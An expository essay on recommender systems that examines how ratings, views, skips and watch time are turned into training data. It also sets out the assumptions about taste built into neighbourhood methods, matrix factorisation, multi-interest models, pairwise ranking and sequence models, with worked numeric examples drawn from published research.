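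The noise term covers the user's mood, the company and the difficulty of expressing an experience in stars. Take a film with a common appeal of 3.5 and a user who adds half a star to everything. The film suits her badly (−1), but she watches it with good friends (+0.5), so she gives it 3.5. Her rating equals the film's common appeal, so it doesn't show that the film was a poor match for her. Subtracting her average would remove the generosity only if generosity is what makes her average high, and it may be high because she is good at choosing films.

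People also change their answers, as the Bellcore researchers found when they collected the same ratings twice. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) measured this inconsistency for films as a root-mean-square error, a typical gap between two ratings that gives large gaps extra weight, and found values from 0.557 to 0.816 stars. The figure would be 0.58 if people moved a third of their ratings by one star and repeated the rest, and 0.82 if they moved two thirds. *Rate it again*, which the same researchers and Nava Tintarev presented at RecSys later that year, made recommendations more accurate by asking people to re-rate items and using their answers to clean the data before training.

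Chen and colleagues report that 1,444 pairs of repeat ratings on the film site MovieLens, entered a median of three years apart, correlated at 0.86. Only 49% matched exactly on the site's half-star scale. They treat this agreement as a reference rather than a ceiling on accuracy, because the earlier rating is also noisy. If the noise in the two ratings is independent, predictions based on exact knowledge of members' stable tastes would correlate with their new ratings at √0.86, or about 0.93.

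The recommender can also distort ratings. In experiments cited by Chen and colleagues, people shifted their own ratings towards the predicted rating they were shown. A site that shows predicted stars and then trains on the ratings it collects is partly training on its own output.

Most people don't answer survey questions. When MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen, 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video app Kuaishou shows a one-tap satisfaction question on roughly 0.5% of video views and that users answer fewer than 2% of these questions, which comes to fewer than 100 answers per million views. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so that viewers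 have seen enough to judge. This is reasonable, but a viewer who swipes away from a minute-long video after three seconds can't use the question to report that she disliked it.

### Turning use into preference

A company that cannot get ratings can log use instead. The standard way of coding such a log comes from Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, who built a recommender for a digital television service. They had four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes and no ratings. For each user and programme, the log gave *r*, the number of times the user had watched the programme, with fractions for partial viewings. They split *r* into two numbers:

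preference *p* = 1 if *r* > 0, and 0 if *r* = 0

confidence *c* = 1 + α × *r*

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with use, and they report that α = 40 gave good results.

| What the user did | *r* | Preference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched the programme | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turned off an hour-long programme after ten minutes | 0.17 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Watched it once to the end | 1 | 1 | 41 |
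| Watched it every week for four weeks | 4 | 1 | 161 |

The model gives every user and every programme an embedding and multiplies the two to predict *p*. Each error adds a penalty of *c* × (*p* − prediction)². If the prediction is 0.6 and the user watched the programme once, the penalty is 41 × 0.4², or about 6.6. If she never watched it, the penalty is 1 × 0.6², or 0.36. Training reduces the total penalty, so it pushes predictions strongly towards 1 for programmes the user watched and only weakly towards 0 for those she didn't.

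The model therefore treats a programme the user has never seen as something she mildly dislikes. Hu and colleagues describe the zero more carefully, as a low-confidence belief that she has no preference for the programme, because she may not know it exists. But their formula has no separate value for "unknown", and a zero lowers the prediction whatever the reason for it.

Each zero has little weight, but there are so many that together they can outweigh the recorded viewings. The service aired about 17,000 programmes in those four weeks, and the average box had a record for about 107. With α = 40 and one viewing each, those 107 programmes would have a combined weight of about 4,400, compared with about 16,900 for the programmes with no record.

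The scheme can also record dislike as preference. A viewer who turns a programme off after ten minutes because she hates it gets a preference of 1, with more confidence than if she had never come across it. Hu and colleagues say designers could require a minimum amount of viewing before *p* becomes 1, and in their own test data they ignored viewings of less than half a programme.

A larger *r* is meant to indicate more confidence, not more liking. A viewer may see her favourite film once and tune in every week to a series she quite likes. Both get a preference of 1, but the model weights an error on the series almost four times as heavily as an error on the film, so training prioritises fitting the series.

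The television data needed further repairs. Recorders that ran for many hours a day had logged hundreds of viewings of a single programme, so Hu and colleagues switched to a logarithm:

*c* = 1 + α × log(1 + *r*/ε), with ε = 0.00000001

With ε this small, a hundred viewings add only a quarter more confidence than one. Watching 1% of a programme, however, adds three quarters as much as watching all of it, which seems far too much when someone is just flicking through channels. The method also discounts successive programmes on the same channel, since the viewer might have fallen asleep. The third programme after a change of channel counts for half, and the fifth for about 2%. The discount is the same whether the viewer is asleep or still enjoying the channel.

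The coding had a large effect on accuracy. Hu and colleagues ranked all the programmes for each household and recorded the positions of those it watched the following week. The top of the list was 0%, and a random order would average 50%. With 100 numbers per embedding, a model trained on raw *r* averaged 13.40%. Replacing *r* with *p* lowered this to 10.49%, and adding the confidence weights lowered it to 8.56%. These are gains in predicting what people will watch next, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender should help people find things they would otherwise have missed, rather than predict what they will watch.

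Their log also records each account as one person. They had expected more accurate predictions for heavy viewers, about whom they had more data, but accuracy was about the same for all accounts except those with almost no history. They suspected that several people were sharing the most heavily used televisions.

Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* that researchers have rarely tested the assumption that the more someone uses an item, the more certain it is that they like it. They examined about 11 million interactions with songs on Deezer, a music streaming service, and counted a play of 30 seconds or more as a listen and anything shorter as a skip. The music industry widely uses the same threshold to decide when a stream earns money, so a payment rule also serves as a definition of interest. The chance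 that a user would listen rather than skip rose with the number of earlier plays, peaked at about ten and then declined, as people warmed to a song with familiarity and later tired of it.

A song with forty plays may therefore be one the user is sick of. Sguerra and colleagues replaced plain play counts with weights that reflect how listeners generally behave after a given number of plays and a given time since the last one. On the Deezer data, the model's top ten suggestions then included 2.47% of the songs users went on to play, up from 2.39%. The gain is small, but at least half of the user–song pairs in the training data had only one play, so a better treatment of repeats had little room to help. The new weights are also sums over interactions, so a song with forty plays will usually still count for more than one with ten. Hu and colleagues' rule therefore still seems usable for choosing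 the next song, even though it looks wrong about the fortieth play.

### What the log leaves out

A person picks films she expects to enjoy, watches some of them and rates some of those. Her ratings therefore differ from the ones she would have given the films she didn't rate. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after they account for everything else on record.

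MovieLens has unusual data on which films people go on to rate, because members stated their expectations before watching. They later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one star. If a member had 1,000 films of each kind and her expectations were right, she would give five stars to 102 films and one star to 6. Her ratings would average 4.8 stars, although the true average over all 2,000 films would be 3.

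A model trained only on recorded ratings treats unrated films as if they resembled the rated ones. Hu and colleagues instead code everything unwatched as a zero, which they treat as a mild dislike. Neither approach can be right for every film, since a user avoided some on purpose and has never heard of others. Hu and colleagues knew that a more careful analysis would vary the confidence in the zeros, for instance where a programme ran on an unusual channel or clashed with a favourite, but they used a single value because it saved a lot of computation. Some later methods, which Sguerra and colleagues review, give a zero more weight when the item is popular, on the assumption that a user who ignored it probably knew about it.

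Logging exposure avoids part of this problem, but the log still doesn't show which of the displayed items a user looked at. People tend to start at the top of a list and often stop before the end, so an item near the bottom may get few clicks only because few people reached it.

Search engines have the same problem, and a model designed for them separates the steps. In the version taught in the University of Toronto's *Recommender System Objectives*, a set of lecture slides, the user clicks if she examines a result and it attracts her, and after the click she may or may not be satisfied. If examination depends only on position and attraction only on the item, then

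click rate = chance of examination × chance of attraction

Suppose 80% of users examine the top position and 20% examine a lower one. The top item has a click rate of 40% and the lower item has 20%. Dividing each click rate by the chance of examination gives 50% for the top item and 100% for the lower one. Everyone who examined the lower item clicked on it, though it received only half as many clicks as the top item.

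Engineers usually make this correction by weighting each click, so that they can train a model on the weighted clicks. A click at the top counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 clicks, and a click lower down counts as 1/0.2, or 5 clicks. After 1,000 displays of each item, the 400 clicks at the top become 500 and the 200 lower down become 1,000. The method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that the event could enter the log.

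The method works only if the propensities are right, and a list of clicks does not contain them. A company can estimate them by randomly swapping items between positions for some users and comparing the clicks on the same item in each position, but those users see a worse list. Errors matter most when the propensity is small. If 25% of users examine the lower position rather than 20%, the true figure for the lower item is 80%, but a company that wrongly estimates the propensity at 15% gets 133%, which is impossible.

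Other assumptions are harder to check. Whether users examine an item may depend on the item as well as its position, since a lurid picture can draw the eye from anywhere. Users may also click on the top result because they trust the ranking, as the eye-tracking studies of search suggest. Weighting clicks cannot correct for items that the system never displayed, because they have no clicks to weight. Even a perfect correction would measure how attractive an item is rather than how satisfied users are with it, so clickbait could still score highly.

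Chen and colleagues used the same method to deal with selective ratings. Only 551 of the expectations in their data led to a rating that met their conditions. They estimated how likely each expectation was to lead to a rating, using the expectation itself, the member's certainty, the film's popularity and several other records. They then weighted each rated film by the inverse of that probability. The correlation between members' expectations and their later ratings was about 0.75 after weighting, compared with 0.69 before.

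To get that figure, Chen and colleagues left out films with fewer than 195 earlier ratings, because members almost never rated obscure films. The unequal weights made the remaining 496 cases about as informative as 170 equally weighted ones. They also had to assume that, once the recorded variables are known, whether a member rates a film does not depend on the rating she would give. A member who stops watching a bad film halfway through and never rates it breaks that assumption, and the data would not show it.

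### Minutes watched

Unlike a click, watch time distinguishes a glance from a full viewing. But a viewer who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute logs four times as much watch time as a viewer who finishes a 15-second clip. Dividing by the video's length reverses the order, giving 10% to the first viewing and 100% to the second, even though finishing a 15-second clip is only weak evidence that the viewer liked it.

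Watch time depends partly on a video's length, a distortion known as duration bias. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), Liu, Han and colleagues at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, say this bias leads systems to recommend too many long videos. Most earlier corrections compared a watch time only with those for videos of similar length. One estimated how long a viewer would have stayed if the video had not ended, since someone who finishes a 15-second clip might have watched for a minute.

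Liu and colleagues correct each watch time by converting it to the share of the video's viewers who watched for that long or less. If five people watched a video for 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 seconds, the person who watched for 40 seconds gets 4/5, or 0.8. The researchers also rank the watch time within the viewer's own history of videos of similar length, so that someone who watches everything to the end doesn't appear to love everything. They can then combine the two ranks into one score.

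Ranking viewers within a video removes the effect of its length, but also the effect of everything else that makes one video better than another. With many viewers, the average rank is one half for every video. Liu and colleagues prove this and count it as an advantage, calling the values "bias-free". A brilliant lecture that holds most people for ten minutes therefore gets the same average as a dull one that loses most of them in ten seconds. Equal averages would be right only if every average difference between videos were a distortion, and surely some videos are better than others. Comparing a video with the others in the viewer's own history restores part of the difference, because a good video will rank high among the things she watches.

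On a public set of viewing data from Kuaishou, a simple network trained on these ranks predicted watch times with an average error of about 18.1, compared with 19.8 for the best earlier method. Liu and colleagues calculated these errors after converting the ranks back into ordinary watch times. The method therefore predicts watch time well, but this test can't establish whether a rank of 0.8 is better evidence of liking than 40 seconds was.

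"Debiasing" can also mean, more modestly, correcting a model's predictable errors. *DADF* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that a watch-time predictor at Kuaishou overestimated short viewings and underestimated long ones. The same pattern appeared in each of four groups of videos sorted by length, so length did not explain it. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a viewer watches a certain kind of video for 10 seconds half the time and for 50 seconds the other half, the best single prediction is 30 seconds, which is always wrong by 20. *DADF* corrected only the part of the error that was predictable from information the system already had. In the most successful of three live tests, the time people spent on the app rose by 0.649% per device. The paper doesn't claim to have separated interest from video length. Its correction makes watch time easier to predict, but doesn't make it a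 better measure of anything else.

### Signs of dislike

Hu and colleagues list the lack of negative feedback as the first peculiarity of implicit feedback. A television log records what people watched, but not what they would hate. Designers who train on such a log often pick some unwatched items at random and treat them as rejected. This takes less computation than coding every unwatched item as a zero, but it carries the same risk, since one of those items might have become the user's favourite.

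Short-video apps collect more behavioural data because they fill the screen with one video at a time, and the user has to respond to each one, even if only by letting it play. This also removes much of the position bias, although viewers are still more tired by the fiftieth video of the evening than they were at the first.

A skip remains ambiguous. Somebody who skips a song on first hearing may dislike it, but somebody who skips it after thirty plays probably likes it and isn't in the mood. Deezer users treated songs they had never played differently from those they had, and Sguerra and colleagues think later behaviour reflects preferences better, because curiosity affects the first encounter. Some logs don't record how long people listened, so researchers have to infer the skips. In a public data set from the music site Last.fm, Sguerra and colleagues counted a skip whenever a user's next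 song began within 30 seconds. They found fewer skips that way and trusted them less.

Blocks, reports and "not interested" buttons are clearer signals, because people use them to object. But people use them only when they are annoyed enough, and mild boredom, which is surely much more common, is recorded only as a shorter viewing.

### Sequences, item codes and written profiles

Many current systems take a user's history as a long sequence of events, each with an item, an action and a time. Hu and colleagues' *r* is a total, so ten plays last January and ten plays yesterday give the same value. With a sequence, the designer no longer has to assume that taste stays fixed over the period or decide in advance how much a repeat should count. The timing is informative, since Deezer users were especially likely to play a song through if they had last heard it a few minutes or about 24 hours before.

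Recent behaviour can matter a good deal even in an older kind of model. Chen and colleagues trained one on MovieLens ratings. Its predictions correlated with members' later ratings at 0.42 when it used a monthly snapshot, and at 0.54 when it also used the ratings each member had made since. Much of the difference came from new members, who had no data in the snapshot.

A sequence may help when several people share a television, since cartoons at four o'clock and thrillers at ten form a pattern that total viewing would hide. But it still consists of events that somebody chose to define and log, and of responses to whatever the previous version of the system displayed. A longer history adds more events selected in the same way, so length alone does not solve the problem of missing data.

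Learned item codes are derived from an item's content. Many older systems gave each item an arbitrary number, and the model learned about the item only from people's responses, so it had no information about a new video. To make a learned code, a network first turns the words, pictures and sound of a pasta video into an embedding. The system finds the closest of, say, 256 reference embeddings and records its number, 17. It subtracts that reference, finds the closest match for the remainder, and then does the same again, giving a code such as 17-203-5. Another pasta video might get 17-203-88, and a model that has learned how people respond to the first can apply some of that to the second before anyone has watched it. Three such numbers allow nearly 17 million codes.

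Designers who use codes based on an item's content don't have to assume that an item without clicks has no distinguishing features, but they do assume that items with similar content appeal to similar people. This is often true of pasta, but a political speech and a parody of it may share most of their words and appeal to very different people. The model also still learns what the codes mean to users from clicks and time spent, so the faults in those data remain.

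A user profile can also be written in natural language. A language model receives a user's history and writes a description such as "enjoys slow documentaries about the sea, avoids horror", which the recommender uses as an input. The description can cover films that no similar user has watched. It can also state an exception or a dislike, which Hu and colleagues' coding could not do. Unlike an embedding, the description is readable, and the user can correct it if the company lets her. Hildebrandt wants recommenders that rely on user participation rather than "reductive user modeling", and an editable profile is a step in that direction if the edits change the recommendations. But each edit is explicit feedback, and the response rates at MovieLens and Kuaishou give little reason to expect many edits.

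Without those edits, the profile is another inference from the log. Suppose Bea clicks on headlines about treatments for her illness, although most of the articles disappoint her, and a language model gives her the profile "loves medical news". "Loves" sounds like something she said, but the model inferred it from her clicks. That inference depends on an assumption about how clicks relate to wants, and the assumption is harder to find here than the α in a formula.

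A description of someone's general tastes also leaves out what she knows about a particular item, such as a film whose trailer didn't interest her or that a friend kept telling her to see. Chen and colleagues compared members' own forecasts with everything their models could extract from the ratings. Adding a member's forecast for the film in question reduced the squared error of the predictions by 26%, but they could detect no improvement from adding summaries of her forecasts for other films. The sample was small, and its 277 members were among the few who had answered the prompt. A well-written paragraph might do better than these numerical summaries, but it would still leave out what she knows about the particular film.

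## Learning models: what each assumes about taste

After designers have coded the log, a learning model uses it to predict how people will respond to items they have not yet seen. Hildebrandt (2018), in *Preregistration of machine learning research design*, calls this kind of learning "a type of compression", because a mathematical function replaces a huge dataset. The developer decides beforehand which functions the model can learn, a set called the hypothesis space. If it contains only straight lines, the model will fit a straight line even to curved data. Hildebrandt notes that developers can compress the same data in different ways, depending on the task and on how they measure success.

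Suppose Dora has watched a jazz concert and a horror film on a video service. A model based on what similar viewers watched might recommend a popular quiz show. A model that represents her as one point on a map of tastes might recommend a horror film about a jazz band, and a model that represents her as two points might recommend another concert and another horror film. All three models fit her two viewings, but they make different assumptions about how one taste relates to another.

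A more detailed hypothesis space may let the learner fit accidents, such as the evening when Dora's brother chose the film, and then predict badly on new data. A coarser one may miss connections that matter. Hildebrandt also objects that science normally starts with an explanation and derives predictions from it, whereas machine learning starts with a set of functions and no explanation of why any of them should hold. This is only partly true of recommenders, because their designers usually choose a family of functions based on a rough theory of taste, which is often simple enough to state and test on examples.

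### People who agreed before

Neighbourhood methods predict a person's response from the responses of people who resemble her. *GroupLens* measured resemblance by correlating two readers' ratings of the articles both had read. A correlation of +1 means that their ratings rise and fall together, and −1 means that one rises whenever the other falls. To predict how a reader called Ken would rate a new article, the system started from his average and added the other readers' departures from their own averages, weighted by correlation:

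prediction = Ken's average + Σ (correlation × departure) / Σ |correlation|

Suppose Ken's average rating is 3. Meg, whose ratings correlate with his at +1, rates the article 2 points above her average. Lee, whose ratings correlate with Ken's at −0.8, rates it 1 point below his own average. The prediction for Ken is 3 + (2 + 0.8)/1.8, or about 4.6. If only Lee had rated the article, his low rating would raise the prediction for Ken from 3 to 4.

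The method therefore assumes that disagreement persists, just as agreement does. That seems reasonable for political opinion, but Ken and Lee would probably both dislike a garbled article. The formula does work well when people use the rating scale differently. If one reader gives only scores from 3 to 5, another gives only 1 to 3, and their scores correlate perfectly, a 5 from the first becomes a prediction of 3 for the second.

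The builders of GroupLens doubted their own heuristic. They cited a study that found very small correlations between five people's preferences for newswire articles, although a larger group might have contained some better-matched pairs. They also suspected that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so they kept a separate table of ratings for each newsgroup. Their system therefore assumed that agreement carried over within a newsgroup but not beyond it, although the people who set up the newsgroups had drawn those boundaries for other reasons.

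Many later systems compare items instead of people, and recommend items that share an audience with those a user has already chosen. A common measure of similarity, which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) give in *BPR*, is

similarity = viewers of both items / √(viewers of one × viewers of the other)

Suppose 100 people watched Dora's concert. Fifty of them also watched a quiz show that had 10,000 viewers, and twenty also watched a second concert that had 100. A designer who simply counts shared viewers will recommend the quiz show. Cosine similarity instead divides the number of shared viewers by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. The quiz show then scores 50/1,000, or 0.05, and the second concert scores 20/100, or 0.20, so the concert is recommended. Dividing in this way assumes that watching the same popular programme is weak evidence that two people have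 similar tastes. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from the designer rather than the viewing log.

### Taste as a point on a map

Matrix factorisation became prominent during the Netflix contest. It gives every user and every item a list of numbers and predicts a rating from the dot product of the two lists, the same multiply-and-add score that X uses to find posts. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, write the prediction as

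*r̂* = *p* · *q* + *b* + *c* + μ

where *p* is the user's list, *q* is the item's list, *b* is an allowance for items that people generally rate highly, *c* is an allowance for generous users, and μ is an overall constant. Training chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ (*r* − *r̂*)² + λ × (the sum of the squares of the numbers in the lists)

The first sum is over the recorded ratings. The second term, called a regulariser, penalises large parameter values, which makes it harder for the model to fit chance patterns in those ratings.

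The designer chooses how many numbers the model uses to describe taste, but not what each one means. Training may or may not produce one that corresponds to jazz and another that corresponds to horror. The approach assumes that a few dozen or a few hundred numbers can describe everyone's taste, and that an item's overall appeal is the sum of the appeal of its separate qualities.

Averaging a person's viewings can give odd results. Suppose the concert is (1, 0), the horror film is (0, 1), and the horror film about a jazz band is (0.71, 0.71), so that all three lists have length 1. A system that averages Dora's two viewings gets (0.5, 0.5), which it rescales to length 1 as (0.71, 0.71). The jazz-band horror film then scores 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, or 1.0, while the concert and the horror film score 0.71 each. The system therefore ranks a kind of film she has never watched above both kinds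 she has.

Fitting Dora's list by least squares instead of averaging still predicts a high rating for the crossover. If she rated each item 1, the list (1, 1) predicts both ratings exactly, and it predicts 1.41 for the crossover. She may well enjoy the film, since people often like a mixture of two things they like, but with these two dimensions the model cannot represent someone who enjoys jazz and horror equally and dislikes them together. A third dimension could represent such people, though training would use it that way only if there were enough of them to reduce the total error.

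The averaged point can also be unrelated to the user's interests. In *PinnerSage*, Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues (2020) describe a user of the image-sharing site Pinterest who likes painting, shoes and science fiction. When they merged the embeddings of three of her images, the result best matched the concept "energy boosting breakfast".

Pal and colleagues warn of another side effect when a system learns user and item embeddings together, as matrix factorisation does. To give one user high scores for both paintings and shoes, the system may move the two closer to each other, which also makes them closer for every other user. They avoid this by taking the item embeddings from a separate model and keeping them fixed.

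### Several points for one person

Multi-interest models give each user several lists, and one simple version takes an item's highest score from any of them. If Dora has the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), the concert and the horror film both score 1.0 and the crossover scores 0.71, which reverses the order even though she has not watched anything new.

*Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2005 proposal for online shopping. It attracted little attention until 2019, when a system called MIND used several lists per user on the home page of the Chinese shopping app Tmall. Li and colleagues point out that items also have several sides. *Life Is Beautiful* is a romance, a comedy and a war film, so we can't tell which of these interests a person just because they watched it.

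The designer has to decide how many interests a person has. Pinterest's system takes the images a user acted on in the past 90 days and starts with each one in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups, and stops when the closest remaining groups are more than a set distance apart. A light user may end up with three to five groups and a heavy user with 75 to 100. The set distance determines, for example, whether watercolours and oil paintings count as one interest or two.

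Each group is represented by one of the images the user actually saved or clicked, the one closest to the rest, so the system can't drift off to breakfast. Searching on every group would cost too much and would flood the user with unrelated images. The system therefore draws three groups at a time, favouring those with the highest importance score:

importance = Σ e^(−λ × age of the action)

Here λ sets how quickly old actions lose influence. A person who saved forty kitchens last week and one wheelchair ramp will see mostly kitchens, even if she needs the ramp far more.

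Pal and colleagues tested whether representing a user by several points worked better than using one. They measured how often a representation lay close to the next image the user acted on, with her latest image alone as the baseline. An average of her past images, weighted towards recent ones, was close 25% more often than the baseline. Three group averages did so 98% more often, but the test counted whichever of the three was closest to the next image, while the single average allowed only one attempt. The comparison is still informative about a feed, which has room for recommendations from several groups at once. Picking the closest of all her past images, again with hindsight, gave the upper limit of 140% more often than the baseline.

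A model designed on the assumption that people have several tastes can still end up treating them as having a single blended taste. This can happen through interest collapse, in which a user's lists drift together during training until they retrieve much the same items. *MIMA* (2026) attributes this to each training example containing only one chosen item. The model matches that item to one of the user's lists, so it never has to divide several of her choices among them. If collapse is complete, Dora's two lists both become (0.71, 0.71) and the crossover returns to the top. *GemiRec* (2025) reports relatively severe collapse in ComiRec, an influential earlier multi-interest model.

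### Chosen items against unchosen ones

The training objective can change while the theory of taste stays the same. Hu and colleagues trained their television model to predict 1 for programmes a household had watched and 0 for the rest. Rendle and colleagues object that the programmes the model must later rank are among those it was trained to score as 0. A model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly would give them all 0 and could not rank them. Such models work only because regularisers and similar devices prevent an exact fit.

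Rendle and colleagues train on pairs instead. For each user, they take an item she chose, *i*, and an item she did not choose, *j*, and adjust the model so that *i* scores higher. The method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, maximises

Σ ln σ(score of *i* − score of *j*) − λ × (the sum of the squares of the model's numbers)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability that the user prefers *i*. A chosen item that scores 2 points more than an unchosen one gets a probability of 0.88. If it scores 2 points less, the probability is 0.12. Training adjusts the model about seven times as strongly for the second pair, because the push on each pair is proportional to one minus the probability.

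The derivation assumes that users act independently and that how a user orders one pair of items does not depend on how she orders any other. Its strongest assumption is that she prefers every item she chose to every item she did not. For an average household in the television data, this implies about 1.8 million preferences, and those involving programmes the household had never heard of may well be false. If Dora turned off a film after ten minutes and the system logs it as chosen, the method will rank it above the film that will become her favourite next year, because she has not chosen that one yet.

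The method also infers no preference between two chosen items, so a programme watched once counts the same as one watched every week unless designers add a way to distinguish them. Hu and colleagues' confidence weights did use that difference. Pairwise training, however, never requires two unwatched items to have the same score, so the model can rank them.

Rendle and colleagues compared training objectives on purchases from an online shop and on a sample of Netflix data with the star scores removed. They hid one choice per user and measured how often the model scored the hidden item above an item the user had never chosen. Three of their systems used the same factorisation formula, which represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, and differed only in training. On the Netflix sample, the pairwise version with 8 numbers per list did about as well as one trained in the style of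 Hu and colleagues with 128. A plain least-squares version got worse as its lists grew longer, because it fitted the training data too closely.

This result is good evidence that the objective affects the ranking, but weaker evidence that the pairwise objective describes taste better. As Rendle and colleagues explain, the test score is closely related to their objective, since both reward putting chosen items above unchosen ones. The test also shares the assumption that users prefer the items they chose to those they didn't. A model would score lower for ranking a film the user would love but didn't know about above the hidden choice.

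### Which items a user can reach

Models also differ in which items a user can get by changing her own ratings. Dean and colleagues study this by keeping the items' lists fixed and recomputing the user's list whenever her ratings change. An item is reachable for her if some permitted set of ratings would bring it into her recommendations.

When the system recommends only one item, geometry determines which items it can choose. If each item is a pin on a board, with its list of numbers as coordinates, and a rubber band is stretched around all the pins, only items at the corners of the band can ever rank first. Suppose the catalogue contains the concert at (1, 0), the horror film at (0, 1), a cookery show at (−1, −1) and a mild crossover film at (0.4, 0.4), which lies inside the band. For a user whose two numbers are both positive, the crossover scores at most 80% as much as the better of the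 concert and the horror film. If both her numbers are negative, the cookery show beats it. If one is positive and the other negative, the item that matches the positive number beats it. No rating that anyone could give will make the crossover the top recommendation, even for the person who would love it most.

Real systems recommend several items at once and usually leave out those the user has already seen, which gives inner items a better chance of being recommended. Dean and colleagues tested this with ten million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. For each film, they checked whether the system would recommend it to a user whose list of numbers was identical to the film's. A film that failed this test might still be recommended to a user with a different list, so their figures are minimums. With 16 numbers per list, about 60% of films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films.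 With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% did.

The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings. This may be because training leaves a film with few ratings close to zero on the map, where it is more likely to fall inside the band. Dean and colleagues worry that films the system never recommends will then collect even fewer ratings. Popularity alone did not determine which films failed, since some passed and others failed at the same level of popularity.

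Longer lists make the system harder for a user to steer. To give her list any set of values, she needs control over at least as many sufficiently different ratings as the list has numbers, which could mean 16 films or 512. In a further test with 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films, small models made more films reachable for people with short histories, while large models did so for people with long ones. The small models also did better when users could only react to five new films and could not edit old ratings. Users could reach slightly more films when those five were picked at random than when they were the five with the highest predicted ratings.

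Reachability is a weak condition, since a film counts as reachable even if Dora would have to give bad marks to everything she loves before the system recommended it. Dean and colleagues separately measure how far the required ratings are from the ones she gave or, for new films, from the ones the model predicts for her. The percentages describe what is possible under the model, but few users would ever discover the ratings they needed.

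### Which lists an embedding can produce

A recommender usually returns a set of items, and a user may want a set that no single list of numbers can retrieve. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study this problem for text search, where a query has an embedding just as a user does in a recommender. Suppose there are *n* documents and the system returns the best *k*. Every embedding has length 1 and contains *d* numbers, and each wanted document must outscore each unwanted one by at least 2γ. If some query can retrieve every possible set of *k* documents, then

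number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

In the proof, two queries that retrieve different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because each retrieves a document that the other does not. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and only a limited number fit into the available space.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, retrieving every possible set of 10 documents from a million takes at least 52 numbers. Every set of 100 takes at least 425, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Systems that search the whole web generally use fewer than 1,000 numbers.

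These are only minimums, so Weller and colleagues also looked for the best that any embedding could do. They dropped the text and had a computer use the right answers to adjust the numbers for documents and queries directly, until the top two documents were correct for every possible pair. They added documents until this failed. For 100 documents, the formula requires at least 4 numbers per embedding, but the computer needed about 18. Extending the trend suggests that 512 numbers would be enough for all pairs among about 500,000 documents, and 4,096 for about 250 million, but these estimates go far beyond the small cases tested.

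A test called LIMIT contains 50,000 short descriptions, in ordinary language, of invented people and what they like. It asks 1,000 questions, such as who likes apples, each with two correct answers. The answers all come from the same 46 people and cover nearly every pair among them. Leading embedding models put fewer than 20% of the correct people in their top 100 results. In a smaller version with only those 46 people, the best embedding model's top two results included fewer than 60% of the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 descriptions and all the questions together, answered every question correctly.

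The formula does not fully explain this failure. Twelve numbers were enough for the small version when the computer adjusted them directly, yet the embedding models failed with far more. Training on similar questions hardly helped, so unfamiliar material was not the main cause either. Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the models' design. BM25, an old keyword method, came close to a perfect score on the full test, but it lost nearly 90% of its score on the small version when the researchers replaced words with synonyms.

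How much this matters for recommendation depends on which sets people want. X's small demonstration model uses 256 numbers per embedding. By the same formula, embeddings of that size can retrieve at most about 10^267 different sets of 100 posts, out of about 10^442 possible sets from a million posts. That excludes almost all the possible sets but still allows far more than one per living person, and most of the missing sets are random mixes that nobody would want. The limit matters in practice when someone has an unusual combination of tastes, and Weller and colleagues can't say in advance which combinations an embedding will miss. Their bound also requires every set to be exactly right, while a recommender that gets most of the list right may be good enough.

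### Predicting the next event

Sequence models replace the question of what Dora likes with the question of what she will do next. The model receives her events in order and assigns a probability to each possible next event. Training minimises

−Σ ln (probability the model gave to the event that came next)

If a user plays a thriller to which the model had given a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.6; if the probability was 0.02, the penalty is 3.9. Almost every event in the log serves as a training example, so a log of a billion events supplies nearly a billion examples without anyone labeling them.

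Generative recommenders produce the item itself, often as the learned code that stands for its content. To recommend the pasta video with the code 17-203-5, the model chooses 17, then 203 given 17, then 5 given both. If those steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the video's probability is their product, 0.03. Tencent's *TGR* is an industrial example.

Generating codes can remove the problem of the crossover film. A sequence model that ends with one list of numbers for the user and compares it with every item by dot product shares this problem with matrix factorisation, however large the rest of the model is. A model that generates a code chooses among perhaps 256 values at each step, and a list with at least 256 numbers can give those values any scores. The model could therefore give jazz 48%, horror 48% and the crossover 4%. The designer no longer has to decide how many interests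 Dora has, because the model can learn from her history and everyone else's when people mix their tastes and when they alternate between them.

Next-event training assumes that the future will resemble the past. In her article on proxies, Hildebrandt calls this the most fundamental assumption behind many recommenders and says it is wrong for human behaviour. People sense how a system is treating them and change what they do, so "historical data is not necessarily a good proxy for future data". Her earlier paper contrasts society with the game of Go, whose fixed rules let a program learn through brute computing power.

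A recommender may need the assumption to hold only for a short time, though she is right that it eventually fails. Pinterest recomputes its users' groups every day and runs a second version that follows the current day's actions. A system like this assumes that this afternoon will resemble this morning and the past three months, which is often true enough to predict a click. Her objection is stronger when designers use the same patterns to decide what would be good for Dora next year.

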